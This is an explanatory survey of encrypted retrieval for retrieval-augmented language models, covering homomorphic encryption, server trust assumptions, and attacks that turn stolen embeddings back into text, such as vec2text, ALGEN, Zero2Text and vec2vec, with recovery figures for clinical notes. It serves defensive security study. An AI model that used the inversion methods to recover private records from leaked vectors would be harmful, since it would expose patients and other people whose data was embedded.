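# Retrieval over encrypted embeddings for retrieval-augmented language models: what it hides, what it reveals and what it costs

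## What is retrieval over encrypted embeddings, and whom does it keep out?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question as well as its training. The system usually finds these documents by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Many organisations keep their documents and embeddings, together called the corpus, in space they rent on another company's servers. Retrieval over encrypted embeddings is a family of cryptographic methods that let such a server find the relevant documents while the question, the corpus or both stay encrypted.

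Papers in this field use the word "private" for systems that hide different things from different people. Suppose a small clinic keeps its visit notes with a cloud provider, and a doctor there wants to know which earlier patients developed a rash after starting lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug. Both the notes and the question are confidential. Tremblay Thibault, Killijian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* that someone who matches a physician's searches against the appointment schedule could reconstruct a working diagnosis.

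### One question through an ordinary RAG system

Preparation starts before the doctor asks anything. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into chunking, which cuts the documents into passages, and embedding, which runs each passage through a neural network to get its vector. Passages should be short enough to keep their central point clear but long enough to keep their meaning intact. The clinic uploads the passages and their vectors. Each question then goes through five steps.

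| Step | What happens | What the cloud provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Embed | The clinic's software turns the question into a vector | Nothing, provided the clinic runs the embedding model itself |
| Compare | The server scores the question's vector against the stored vectors | The question's vector, the stored vectors and every score |
| Take the top k | The server keeps the k best-scoring passages, say ten | Which passages scored best |
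| Fetch | The server looks up the text of those passages and returns it | The text |
| Answer | The clinic's software sends the question and the passages to a language model | Nothing new, unless the provider also runs the model |

Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* that attackers can recover substantial parts of a text from its embedding. A provider that holds only the vectors therefore still holds much of what the notes contain.

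Encrypted retrieval keeps out the party that runs the search, but the company that runs the language model still reads the question and the retrieved passages. This limit, marked in the last row of the table, applies to everything that follows. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that encrypts both the documents and the queries, and even there the client decrypts the search results and forwards them to the model as plain text. A clinic that distrusts both companies has to run its own model or find another way to protect the text it sends to the model.

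### How the search finds the nearest vectors

The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question $q$ and a passage $d$, each with $n$ coordinates,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}}.$$

In a two-dimensional example, the question $(0.6,\,0.8)$ scores $0.48+0.48=0.96$ against the passage $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $0.48-0.48=0$ against the passage $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, so the search ranks the first passage higher. All three vectors have length 1, so the denominator of the cosine is 1 and the score is the dot product $q\cdot d$, which takes only multiplications and additions. Most systems scale their embeddings to length 1 beforehand for this reason. For such vectors $\|q-d\|^2=2-2\,q\cdot d$, so ranking by straight-line distance gives the same order as ranking by cosine.

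Scoring every stored vector gives exact results, but the work grows with the size of the corpus. A full scan of the collection Kermarrec and colleagues use, which has 8.8 million passages with 768 coordinates each, takes about 6.8 billion multiplications per question. Large systems therefore use approximate search, in which an index built in advance narrows the search to a small set of candidates likely to contain the true nearest neighbours. The standard measure of the resulting loss in accuracy is recall@10, the share of a question's ten true nearest neighbours that appear among the ten results returned.

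A clustered index, or inverted file (IVF) index, groups vectors around centroids, which are the averages of each group. Kermarrec and colleagues use roughly $\sqrt{N}$ clusters for $N$ vectors, or about 3,000 clusters of about 3,000 passages each in their collection. The search compares the question with the centroids, then scores only the vectors in the nearest few clusters. Searching ten clusters takes about 33,000 comparisons instead of 8.8 million. The search misses a true neighbour that lies just across the border in an unsearched cluster, so finding more of these neighbours means searching more clusters. This takes little extra computation in an ordinary system, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Amora* that each additional cluster in a private system can require another computationally heavy cryptographic request, which limits accuracy in practice.

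A graph index links each vector to some of its near neighbours and searches by following the links. The search starts at a fixed entry point, scores the neighbours of the current vector, moves to the closest candidate it has not yet visited, and stops when no remaining candidate can improve the list of results. The best-known version, HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), stacks several such graphs. A sparse top layer quickly brings the search to the right region, denser layers below refine the position, and the bottom layer holds every vector. Links guide the search more precisely than centroids do, so a graph search visits far fewer vectors to reach the same accuracy, and graph indexes are often faster on ordinary hardware. But they are awkward to protect because each step of the search depends on the question.

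### Why encryption on disk and in transit stops short

The clinic's provider very likely encrypts its disks and network connections already. Disk encryption protects the data if someone steals a drive, and encryption in transit protects it from eavesdroppers on the network. Neither helps during the search. Ordinary nearest-neighbour algorithms need the database and the query unencrypted, as Li, Huang and colleagues note in *PANTHER*, so the server must decrypt both into memory before it can compare them. The provider's operators, an employee with access and an intruder on the running machine can all read them there.

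Homomorphic encryption removes the need to decrypt. It is encryption that lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the secret key can open the result. One simple scheme, due to the cryptographer Oded Regev, shows how this is possible; Wang and colleagues use it in their system. The key holder keeps a secret vector $s$. To encrypt a whole number $\mu$, the key holder draws a random vector $a$ and a small random error $e$, and sends the pair

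$$(a,\;c),\qquad c = a\cdot s + e + \Delta\mu \pmod{Q},$$

where $Q$ is a large modulus and $\Delta$ a large scaling factor, both publicly known. Without $s$, the number $c$ looks random. With $s$, the key holder subtracts $a\cdot s$, which leaves $\Delta\mu+e$, and rounding to the nearest multiple of $\Delta$ removes the error.

Now add two such pairs together. The random parts add up, the errors add up and so do the messages, so the result is a valid encryption of the sum. Multiplying a pair by an ordinary whole number $w$ multiplies the message by $w$ in the same way. These two operations suffice for a dot product between an encrypted question and a readable passage: the server multiplies each encrypted coordinate of the question by the passage's own coordinate, adds the products, and returns an encrypted score without ever having held $s$. (The coordinates first have to become whole numbers,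 at a small loss of precision.)

The errors grow along with the messages, and once the error exceeds half of $\Delta$, rounding gives a wrong answer. This is the basic constraint on homomorphic computation. Larger parameters leave more room for error but make every operation slower. A server that must multiply two encrypted numbers, as it does when the corpus is also encrypted, needs a more complex scheme. Many encrypted vector-search systems use CKKS, a scheme for approximate real numbers.

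### Three settings under one name

If the doctor looks up lamotrigine in a commercial clinical reference, only the question is secret, because the publisher wrote the text and may read it. Downloading the whole reference and searching it locally would hide the question perfectly, but Tremblay Thibault and colleagues note that publishers license such works per seat and allow customers only to query them. Xu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving High-Dimensional Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, give an industrial example in which a customer searches a manufacturer's manuals with the embedding of an unpublished incident report. The manufacturer could infer what had failed just from which manuals the customer consulted.

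Several systems hide the query but let the server read the corpus. Henzinger, Dauterman and colleagues, in *Private Web Search with Tiptoe*, describe a search engine that covers hundreds of millions of documents and reveals nothing about the query to its own servers. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *GoldenRetriever*, also leave the corpus in plaintext and encrypt only the question's vector. Their server compares each encrypted score with a threshold and multiplies each document by an encrypted number, close to 1 if the score passes and close to 0 if it doesn't. This blanks out the rejected documents, but the server cannot tell which ones they are, and it sends back all the documents in encrypted form.

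The clinic's own visit notes call for something else. Here the corpus is private, its owner is also the one who searches it, and the cloud provider should be able to read neither the notes nor the questions. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, lay out one query from start to finish for a corpus of 1.39 billion image vectors:

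1. The client encrypts the query vector and sends it. The server scores it, under encryption, against about 1,000 coarse centroids and returns the encrypted scores.
2. The client decrypts the scores, picks the 16 best coarse cells and tells the server which they are.
3. The server scores the query against the roughly 18,000 finer centroids in those cells. The client decrypts again and picks the best 32 or 64 clusters.
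4. The server scores the 45,000 to 90,000 vectors in those clusters, and the client decrypts the scores and keeps the top ten.

The server handles only encrypted vectors and scores, but it must be told which cells to open. The design therefore hides the query and the corpus but reveals the access pattern, meaning which stored records or groups of records the server touches for each query. Isozaki and colleagues state that their prototype did not fully implement this design. During the measured runs, the server stored the database in plaintext and encrypted rows as queries reached them. A real deployment would encrypt everything beforehand.

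PRAG and *Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) belong to the same setting, in which one trusted client both owns the data and searches it. Compass searches an HNSW graph held in oblivious RAM (ORAM), storage that reshuffles its contents as the client reads them so that the locations it reads reveal nothing about the data it wants.

In the remaining setting, both parties have something to hide. Suppose the clinic wants to find similar cases among a university hospital's patients. The hospital must not learn about the clinic's patient, and the clinic must not be able to browse the hospital's records. *SANNS* (Chen, Chillotti and colleagues, 2019) requires that the server learn nothing about the query or the result, and that the client learn nothing about the dataset except the result. PANTHER adopts the same requirement, so it must hide even which clusters a query opens. If the client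 could see that a query had opened clusters 1 and 2, it would learn something about the server's data, namely that those two clusters lie close together. The server therefore shuffles its clusters before every query, so that the cluster numbers the client sees are random.

*FRAG* (Zhao, 2024) extends the idea to any number of mutually distrustful organisations, each with its own encrypted vector database. They all use a single shared encryption key, which keeps key management simple but is a poor fit for organisations that distrust each other, because anyone who holds the decryption key can read any ciphertexts (encrypted data) they obtain, including other members' data.

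Comparisons between papers go wrong when they don't specify whom each system protects the data from. Li and colleagues' table comparing PRAG with its predecessors lists SANNS as leaving the documents in plaintext. This is accurate for the server, which owns the documents, but the table has no column to show that SANNS protects them from the client. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by naming that party for each system: the service provider in some cases, and the user in PANTHER's.

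Sources disagree about what Tiptoe hides. Kermarrec and colleagues benchmark it in a setup where the client owns the corpus, and they rank it as the strongest scheme because it hides the vector contents as well as the choice of cluster. Wang and colleagues say that Tiptoe protects only the query, and PRAG's comparison is consistent with this. The mechanism favours the second reading. Kermarrec and colleagues have Tiptoe's server answer with a protocol named SimplePIR, which, according to Wang and colleagues, multiplies a matrix of plain numbers by an encrypted vector. The server can therefore read the matrix. If the clinic used Tiptoe, its visit notes would then be exposed to the server.

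### What the designs assume about the server

Most of these systems assume an honest-but-curious (or "semi-honest") server, which follows the protocol but analyzes everything it sees. Such a server may still gather a lot of information. Kermarrec and colleagues, for example, let theirs keep every query and its timing indefinitely. Chen and colleagues argue that the assumption suits parties that broadly trust each other, such as two hospitals that would share data if the law allowed it. They add that known techniques can strengthen any protocol of this kind against cheating, but make it significantly slower.

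A malicious server may also depart from the protocol, for example by returning false results. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues argue that assuming a weaker adversary contradicts the reason for encrypting. They are concerned partly with integrity, since a server that secretly rescored documents or swapped a passage could steer a diagnosis, and a doctor with an encrypted but unverified answer could not tell. Cheating can also break the secrecy of the query through a reaction attack, in which the server sends back an altered ciphertext and watches whether the client gives up, retries or fetches a particular document. If the client has already decrypted the reply, its behaviour depends on the hidden contents, and the server learns something about them. In Tremblay Thibault and colleagues' protocol, the server commits to its corpus in advance and attaches a proof to every answer, and the client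 checks the proof before decrypting.

Their argument is convincing for the clinic but less so for the two hospitals. A clinic that encrypts because it fears a break-in at the provider has to consider an intruder who controls the machine and may not follow the protocol. Published claims on this point are sometimes hard to reconcile. Zhu and colleagues say that Compass protects data, queries and results from a "fully compromised server", yet Tremblay Thibault and colleagues list Compass among the systems without security against a malicious server.

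The number of servers is a separate assumption. With two servers, a system can use secret sharing, which splits each value into two pieces. To share a bit $x$, the data owner picks a random bit $r$, gives $r$ to one server and gives $r\oplus x$ to the other, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each piece on its own is a random bit that reveals nothing about $x$, so recovering $x$ requires both. *Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) stores a corpus this way on two clouds, because computing similarity on shares takes less computation than under homomorphic encryption.

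All of this depends on the two servers not combining their shares. Hua and Xiao consider that realistic when the clouds are commercial rivals with no incentive to collude. Wang and colleagues argue that non-collusion is hard to enforce in practice, and that clients may trust such schemes less as a result. Their doubt seems fair, since the servers could combine their shares without leaving any trace for the clinic to find.

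The same assumption can apply to systems that are not presented as depending on it. GoldenRetriever has one retrieval server, but a second machine, which runs the language model, holds the secret key because it has to decrypt the selected documents. The doctor's question is sent to the retrieval server encrypted under that key. If the retrieval server passed the ciphertext to the model's operator, the operator could decrypt the question's vector and send it back, so the clinic is relying on the two companies not to collude.

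## What can be read from an embedding that is not encrypted?

If the clinic encrypts the text of its visit notes but leaves their vectors readable so that the provider can run an ordinary search, anyone who copies the database gets several hundred to a few thousand numbers for each passage. Software can often turn these numbers back into text, a process called embedding inversion. Many organisations have assumed that the notes are protected well enough because nobody can read them from the numbers by eye. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered 50–70% of a sentence's words from its embedding, though not their order, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). Later attacks recover whole sentences.

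### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Most current work starts from vec2text, a method that Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced. The attacker has a stolen vector $e$ and can run the embedding model $\phi$ on any text, as any paying customer of a commercial embedding service can. The aim is to find the text whose own embedding lies closest to the stolen one:

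$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\;\cos(\phi(x),\,e).$$

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so Morris and colleagues trained two language models. The first produces an initial guess from the vector alone. The second receives the stolen vector, the vector of the current guess, the difference between the two and the words of the guess, and it writes a better guess. The attacker embeds that guess and repeats the step. One of their targets was a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass, and the method got the name right at once and corrected the other details over four rounds:

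| Round | Birth date guessed | Birthplace guessed | Cosine with the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | 1.00 |

The third guess was missing only a comma. When the cosine similarity reaches exactly 1, the attacker can be confident the text is right without seeing the original, because two different texts very rarely share a vector.

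Morris and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (roughly 25 words), embedded with an open model called GTR-base. The first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages word for word, and keeping several candidate corrections in each round raised this to 92%. Most of the gain comes from embedding each guess. In a separate comparison, fifty rounds recovered 52% of passages exactly with that feedback and 4.2% without it.

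Seputis et al. (2025) tried to reproduce these surprising numbers in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. Using the released models, they recovered 94% of the 32-token passages. They also embedded leaked passwords with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium and 4% of the hard, although the attack had not been trained on passwords. The version of the attack built for GTR-base recovered no passwords.

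### Commercial embedding models

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and ran it on GTR-base for comparison. For each embedding model, they trained a new pair of attack models on about 8.8 million web passages. They then tried to recover 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the percentage recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

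| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

A stronger attack would probably do better, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept only one candidate in each. Morris and colleagues got two to six times as many exact matches when they kept several. Training the attack on text-embedding-3-small took about 61 hours on five graphics processors, which is within reach of a university group or a small criminal group.

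The health figure needs more careful interpretation because these texts are instructions containing words such as "symptom" or "patient", not clinical notes, and many of them follow stock patterns. A language model can produce a stock opening with little help from the vector, and Elaasar and Lopes ran no comparison without the vector to show how much the model supplied on its own. Still, a stock opening about symptoms does not reveal the name of the disease, which an exact match has to include. They also trained each attack only once, so small differences in the table may not reappear if the training is repeated. The gap between 47.4% and 14.8% is much too wide to come from the choice of 800 texts, though a second training run could shift either number.

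### What the attacker needs

Vec2text needs access to the embedding model. Later attacks try to work with less. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (TEIA, 2024) and *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) replace that access with leaked pairs, which are stolen vectors whose texts the attacker also has. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the embedding model but needs no training or leaked pairs. Vec2vec, from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), needs neither the model nor any pairs.

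| Attack | Use of the victim's embedding model | Leaked text-vector pairs |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Millions of texts for training, then every guess | None |
| TEIA | None | About 8,000 |
| ALGEN | None | 1 to 1,000 |
| Zero2Text | About 2,180 queries per text | None |
| vec2vec | None | None, but a large set of vectors |

Vec2text doesn't need a leak of text-vector pairs if the attacker can query the embedding model. Morris and colleagues made their own pairs by embedding public passages, and they put the price of embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each at $35. Some later papers, such as *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), still list vec2text as depending on a huge leak of such pairs.

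ALGEN is for an attacker who cannot query it. The attacker trains a text generator on vectors from a model of their own, using public text. They then embed the leaked texts with that model too, which gives two vectors for each text, $e_V$ from the victim's model and $e_A$ from the attacker's. A least-squares fit finds the matrix $W$ that best converts one kind into the other:

$$\min_W \sum_i \|e_A^{\,i}-e_V^{\,i}W\|^2.$$

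Multiplying any other stolen vector by $W$ maps it into the attacker's own space, where the generator can turn it into text. Chen and colleagues measure success with ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how much of a text's word sequence reappears in the same order. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scores about 41 on two OpenAI models. They also say a single pair is enough for a partially successful attack because it scores 10, but that claim is weak, since random vectors score 7 in their tests. With 30 pairs the score passes 20.

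The leaked pairs also have to resemble the target. ALGEN scored about 15 on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large when Kim and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 general web texts and then attacked passages from MS MARCO, a different web collection.

Zero2Text avoids this problem by fitting a new conversion for each stolen vector. An ordinary language model generates possible next words, and a local embedding model scores the resulting phrases. The attacker sends only the most promising phrases to the victim's embedding model. Each reply gives a new pair of vectors, which the attacker uses to improve the conversion matrix and rescore all the candidates before moving to the next word. Zero2Text scores 26 on the same passages and 25 on biomedical abstracts. Its output is usually a paraphrase. For example, given the vector of a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, it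 produced two sentences that named BACnet and correctly described its use in different words.

Kim and colleagues report that Zero2Text far outperforms vec2text, but they trained vec2text on 1,000 pairs instead of millions, so their comparison has little bearing on an attacker who can spend $35 on training data. The queries Zero2Text needs are not much of an obstacle either. They use about 13,900 tokens per text, so a million stolen vectors would cost about $1,400 at the 2023 price Morris and colleagues quote, plus the attacker's own computing. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method that avoids the repeated queries by reconstructing the text without embedding each guess.

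Vec2vec, a method from Jha and colleagues, can extract information from embeddings without access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Raelijohn and colleagues write that every inversion attack requires one or the other, but vec2vec is a counterexample, although it recovers less. It works because different embedding models arrange the same meanings in similar patterns. Jha and colleagues trained a network to translate between the spaces of two models, using a million vectors from each, computed from different texts. The training rewards translations that look like the other model's vectors, return to their starting point when translated back, and preserve the distances between texts. An attacker can then translate stolen vectors into the space of a familiar model and apply other tools to them. For some pairs of models, this revealed some information about as many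 as 80% of 50 corporate emails, including names, dates and a lunch order. A language model judged whether information had been revealed, and the reconstructions were rough.

An attacker can often find out which embedding model a system uses, so the harder cases may be uncommon. Raelijohn and colleagues identified the model from only the documents a retrieval system returned. They sent the system odd queries, such as strings of random letters, ran the same queries through 13 candidate models, and eliminated each candidate that retrieved different documents. This works only if the attacker has the same corpus, as with a public reference work, and the right model is among the candidates. A thief who has the clinic's vectors can identify the model more simply. The number of coordinates narrows the choice (1,536 for text-embedding-3-small, 1,024 for mistral-embed), and anyone who knows the text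 of one stored passage can embed it with each remaining candidate and look for the result in the database.

### Longer passages

The best results all come from short texts. On web passages averaging 81 tokens, embedded with text-embedding-ada-002, vec2text recovered only 8% exactly, and Seputis and Langerak closely reproduced that figure. A vector has the same number of coordinates however long the text is, so a longer text leaves fewer coordinates per word. The attack also works best at the length it was trained on. On 32-token texts, a version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered 4.8% exactly in Seputis and Langerak's tests, while a version that Morris and colleagues had trained for 32 tokens recovered 60.9%.

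Exact match understates how much these reconstructions reveal. The attack reconstructed only one in twelve of the 81-token passages perfectly, but it recovered most of the words, scoring 84 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. The difference matters more for medical text. Morris and colleagues also attacked clinical notes, cut to 32 tokens and selected so that each contained a name (invented, because the real names had been removed). They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the patients' and staff members' full names. Specific medical terms such as "hypoxic" were among the hardest to recover.

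Reconstructions become poor when texts reach about 128 tokens. Morris and colleagues report word-overlap scores of roughly 50 to 65 on most collections of texts that long. Seputis and Langerak got 36 to 44 on the four collections they retested. The initial guess, without correction, scored about 30 on those four. Some of the overlap must come from common words that any English text would share.

RAG systems often store longer passages than this. Raelijohn and colleagues give the default chunk size of AnythingLLM, a popular open-source RAG tool, as 1,000, apparently in tokens. Even if the unit is characters, that is about 250 tokens, roughly twice the length of the longest texts on which Morris and colleagues tested vec2text. Zero2Text stops at 32 tokens, and Elaasar and Lopes use even shorter texts. The published results therefore do not show that an attacker can reconstruct a typical stored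 passage word for word. Reconstruction gets worse as texts get longer, which suggests that today's methods mostly could not.

But an attacker may not need to recover the wording. For comparison with vec2vec, Jha and colleagues ran a much simpler test on 8,192 patient records. They embedded 2,673 disease descriptions with the same model as the records and listed the ten descriptions closest to each record. Depending on the model, at least one of the ten was correct for 76% to 100% of the records. This measure is lenient because a record can have several diagnoses and one match is enough. When vec2vec translated the vectors between two models with different architectures, the rate fell to between 9% and 36%.

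The simpler test is to search a stolen copy of the index, which requires no inversion. A thief can search it for HIV or a lamotrigine rash and find the matching entries as readily as the clinic could with the original. Longer passages offer little protection against this, as long as the clinic's own searches still find them.

### After a breach

If someone copies a readable vector database, the clinic should assume that the topic of nearly every passage is exposed, along with much of the wording of short entries such as message subjects, medication lines and stored search queries. Names are a particular concern because a name combined with a diagnosis is enough to cause harm. Scanned pages may also be at risk, since *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* extends inversion to indexes built from page images.

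The clinic can change a stolen password, but switching to another embedding model does not protect vectors that have already been stolen. The thief can keep them until a better attack on long passages appears. Elaasar and Lopes recommend applying the same access controls and retention rules to embeddings as to the source text, so a clinic that deletes a patient's notes would also have to delete the vectors made from them.

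Access controls still leave the vectors readable to the provider that runs the search. Proposed remedies include adding noise to the vectors and multiplying them by a secret factor, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that anyone can undo the multiplication by rescaling each vector to length 1. Encryption prevents the provider from reading the vectors, but the server must then rank passages by scores that it cannot read.

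## How does a server score and select vectors it cannot read?

Homomorphic encryption provides the multiplications and additions needed to compute an encrypted similarity score, but not the comparisons needed to pick the ten best scores. How a system works around the missing comparisons largely determines how fast it runs and how much the client can see.

### Arithmetic on packed numbers

Cheon, Kim and colleagues designed CKKS for real numbers with limited precision, which suits embeddings because their coordinates are approximate anyway (*Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*). The client encrypts with a public key and decrypts with a secret key that it never shares. It also gives the server evaluation keys, which let the server perform particular operations on ciphertexts but not decrypt them (Narasimhan, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*,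 2026).

One ciphertext holds a list of numbers, usually several thousand, in positions called slots. Every operation acts on all the slots at once, so adding two ciphertexts with 4,096 slots performs 4,096 additions in a single operation. Much of the engineering in encrypted search goes into keeping those slots full.

Before encrypting, the client turns each real number into a whole number by multiplying it by a scaling factor $\Delta$ and rounding. Real systems use a factor of about a trillion ($2^{40}$), but $\Delta=1{,}000$ is easier to follow. Suppose the client encrypts 0.6 and the server multiplies it by 0.8:

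| Step | Whole number in the slot | Scale | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode 0.6 as 600 and encrypt, which adds a small random error | 601 | 1,000 | 0.601 |
| Multiply by 0.8, encoded as 800 | 480,800 | 1,000,000 | 0.4808 |
| Rescale, dividing by 1,000 | 481 | 1,000 | 0.481 |

The right answer is 0.48. In Regev's scheme, rounding removes the error at decryption. CKKS leaves it in: Cheon and colleagues place the noise after the digits that matter and treat it as one more rounding error, like those in any calculation with decimals. (The leftover noise also creates an extra security condition for anyone who shares decrypted results.)

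Addition leaves the scale unchanged, but each multiplication squares it, so the server has to rescale before the numbers grow too large for the ciphertext to hold. The ciphertext stores whole numbers modulo a large number $Q$, which is a product of several primes, and each rescaling discards one prime. Once the spare primes run out, the server can no longer multiply correctly. The client therefore has to decide when it creates the keys how many multiplications in a row the computation will need, which is its multiplicative depth. More depth requires a larger $Q$, which slows every operation and requires larger ciphertexts for the same level of security. Bootstrapping can restore a used-up ciphertext, but it takes considerable extra computation, so most search systems try to stay within a fixed depth.

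The last basic operation is rotation, which shifts the numbers in all slots by a chosen number of places, with those shifted past one end moving to the other. A dot product needs rotation because addition and multiplication work slot by slot and cannot combine numbers in different slots of the same ciphertext.

### A dot product by multiplying, rotating and adding

Take the question $q=(0.1,\,0.7,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ and the passage $d=(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.1)$, both of length 1. The server holds an encryption of $q$ and computes the following without seeing any of the numbers that depend on it:

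| Operation | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply $q$ by $d$ | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rotate a copy by one place | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Add the two | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Rotate a copy by two places | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Add again | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Every slot now holds the similarity score, 0.72. Each rotation doubles the number of products in every partial sum, so four coordinates take two rotations and 1,024 coordinates take ten.

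Real systems score several passages in one ciphertext. In *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (Kurilenko, 2026), the client first picks 100 candidate passages from a public, compressed copy of the index and tells the server which ones they are. The server then scores the encrypted question against its own readable vectors for those passages. Each vector has 672 coordinates, padded with zeros to 1,024, so a ciphertext with 4,096 slots holds four copies of the question. The server scores four passages with one multiplication and ten rotations, and takes 25 rounds to score all 100. After each round, it multiplies the result by a pattern of ones and zeros that keeps only the four slots containing scores, then shifts those scores so that all 100 end up in one ciphertext.

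This layout cut the server's median time from 1.69 seconds to 0.22 and the reply from 13.1 MB to 132 KB, compared with using a separate ciphertext for each passage. Most of the time saved came from writing out one ciphertext instead of a hundred. The encrypted arithmetic alone became about 3.3 times faster. Time doesn't rise steadily with the number of coordinates, because block sizes are powers of two. Vectors with 768 coordinates took 0.23 seconds, almost the same as vectors with 672, while vectors with 384 fit into half the space and took 0.12 seconds.

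### Why encrypting both sides costs more

Kurilenko's server can read the passages, and this makes every multiplication cheaper. A ciphertext is a pair $(a, c)$ from which the key holder recovers the scaled message, plus noise, as $c-a s$. (In CKKS, $a$, $c$ and $s$ are polynomials, but the algebra is the same.) If the server knows the passage's coordinate $w$, it multiplies both halves of the pair by $w$ and still has a pair. If the coordinate is also encrypted, as $(a', c')$, the server has to multiply two such expressions:

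$$(c-a s)(c'-a' s)=cc'-(ac'+a'c)\,s+aa'\,s^2.$$

The product has three parts, and decrypting it requires both $s$ and $s^2$. To turn it back into an ordinary pair, the server uses an additional evaluation key that contains encrypted $s^2$. This step, called relinearization, is slow and adds more noise. *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) lists rotation and multiplication between two ciphertexts as the basic operations that require the most computation. Kurilenko's system never multiplies two ciphertexts and has no relinearization key.

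*A Note on Efficient Privacy-Preserving Similarity Search for Encrypted Vectors* (Zhao, 2025) replaces the general-purpose scheme with a simpler one that can only add ciphertexts and multiply them by known numbers. These operations are enough to score vectors as long as either the query or the stored vectors are readable.

When the clinic searches the commercial clinical reference, only the question is secret, so the server can multiply the encrypted query by plaintext vectors, which takes less computation. The clinic's visit notes are also secret, so searching them requires multiplying ciphertexts by each other and storing a corpus that encryption makes many times larger.

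### Why the server cannot pick the best score

An ordinary program finds the highest score by storing the best one so far and replacing it whenever it finds a higher one. A server with encrypted scores cannot run this loop because it cannot tell whether a new score is higher, and so whether to replace the stored one. Comparing the ciphertexts directly does not help, because encryption is randomized and a larger number does not produce a larger ciphertext.

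The server can make a choice by arithmetic, without knowing what it chose. Suppose it had an encrypted number $b$ that equals 1 if $x>y$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$b\,x+(1-b)\,y$$

would be an encryption of the larger score. The difficulty is computing $b$. Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, and a polynomial changes smoothly, whereas $b$ has to jump from 0 to 1 at the point where $x$ overtakes $y$.

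### Letting the client choose

The simplest solution is for the server to return all the scores and let the client decrypt and sort them. In Kurilenko's tests with a million stored passages, the client needed about 8 milliseconds to open the reply with its 100 scores. In Isozaki and colleagues' billion-image search, the client also ranks the scores at every level of the index, which keeps the multiplicative depth at 4. For a face-matching task in which the server itself must compute an encrypted yes or no, they need a depth of 11, and the polynomials inside the ciphertexts double in size.

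Returning scores does not scale to a whole corpus. Scores for all 8.8 million passages in the collection that Kermarrec and colleagues use would fill about 2,150 of Kurilenko's ciphertexts, or roughly 280 MB for each question. This is one reason such systems first narrow the search with an index. The client still has to fetch the text of the top-scoring passages, and an ordinary fetch reveals to the server which passages those are.

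Whether the client may see the scores depends on who owns the corpus. The clinic can safely see scores for its own notes, but scores for the university hospital's records could reveal a great deal that the hospital wants to keep from the clinic. Kurilenko demonstrates this with an attack in which a dishonest client encrypts the vector $(1,0,0,\ldots,0)$ instead of a real question. The returned score is the first coordinate of the stored passage's vector. The vector $(0,1,0,\ldots,0)$ gives the second coordinate, and so on. After 672 such queries, which took about 31 seconds, the client had recovered the whole vector, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.99999999. It could then try to turn the vector back into text.

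The attack requires the server to score the same passage every time. Kurilenko's test client ensured this by requesting only that passage. A server could refuse or limit such requests, but this would only slow the client down. Narasimhan describes a similar search across several institutions, in which the parties jointly decrypt every candidate's score to rank the candidates, and says this search is "not private top-*k* retrieval".

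### Comparing with polynomials

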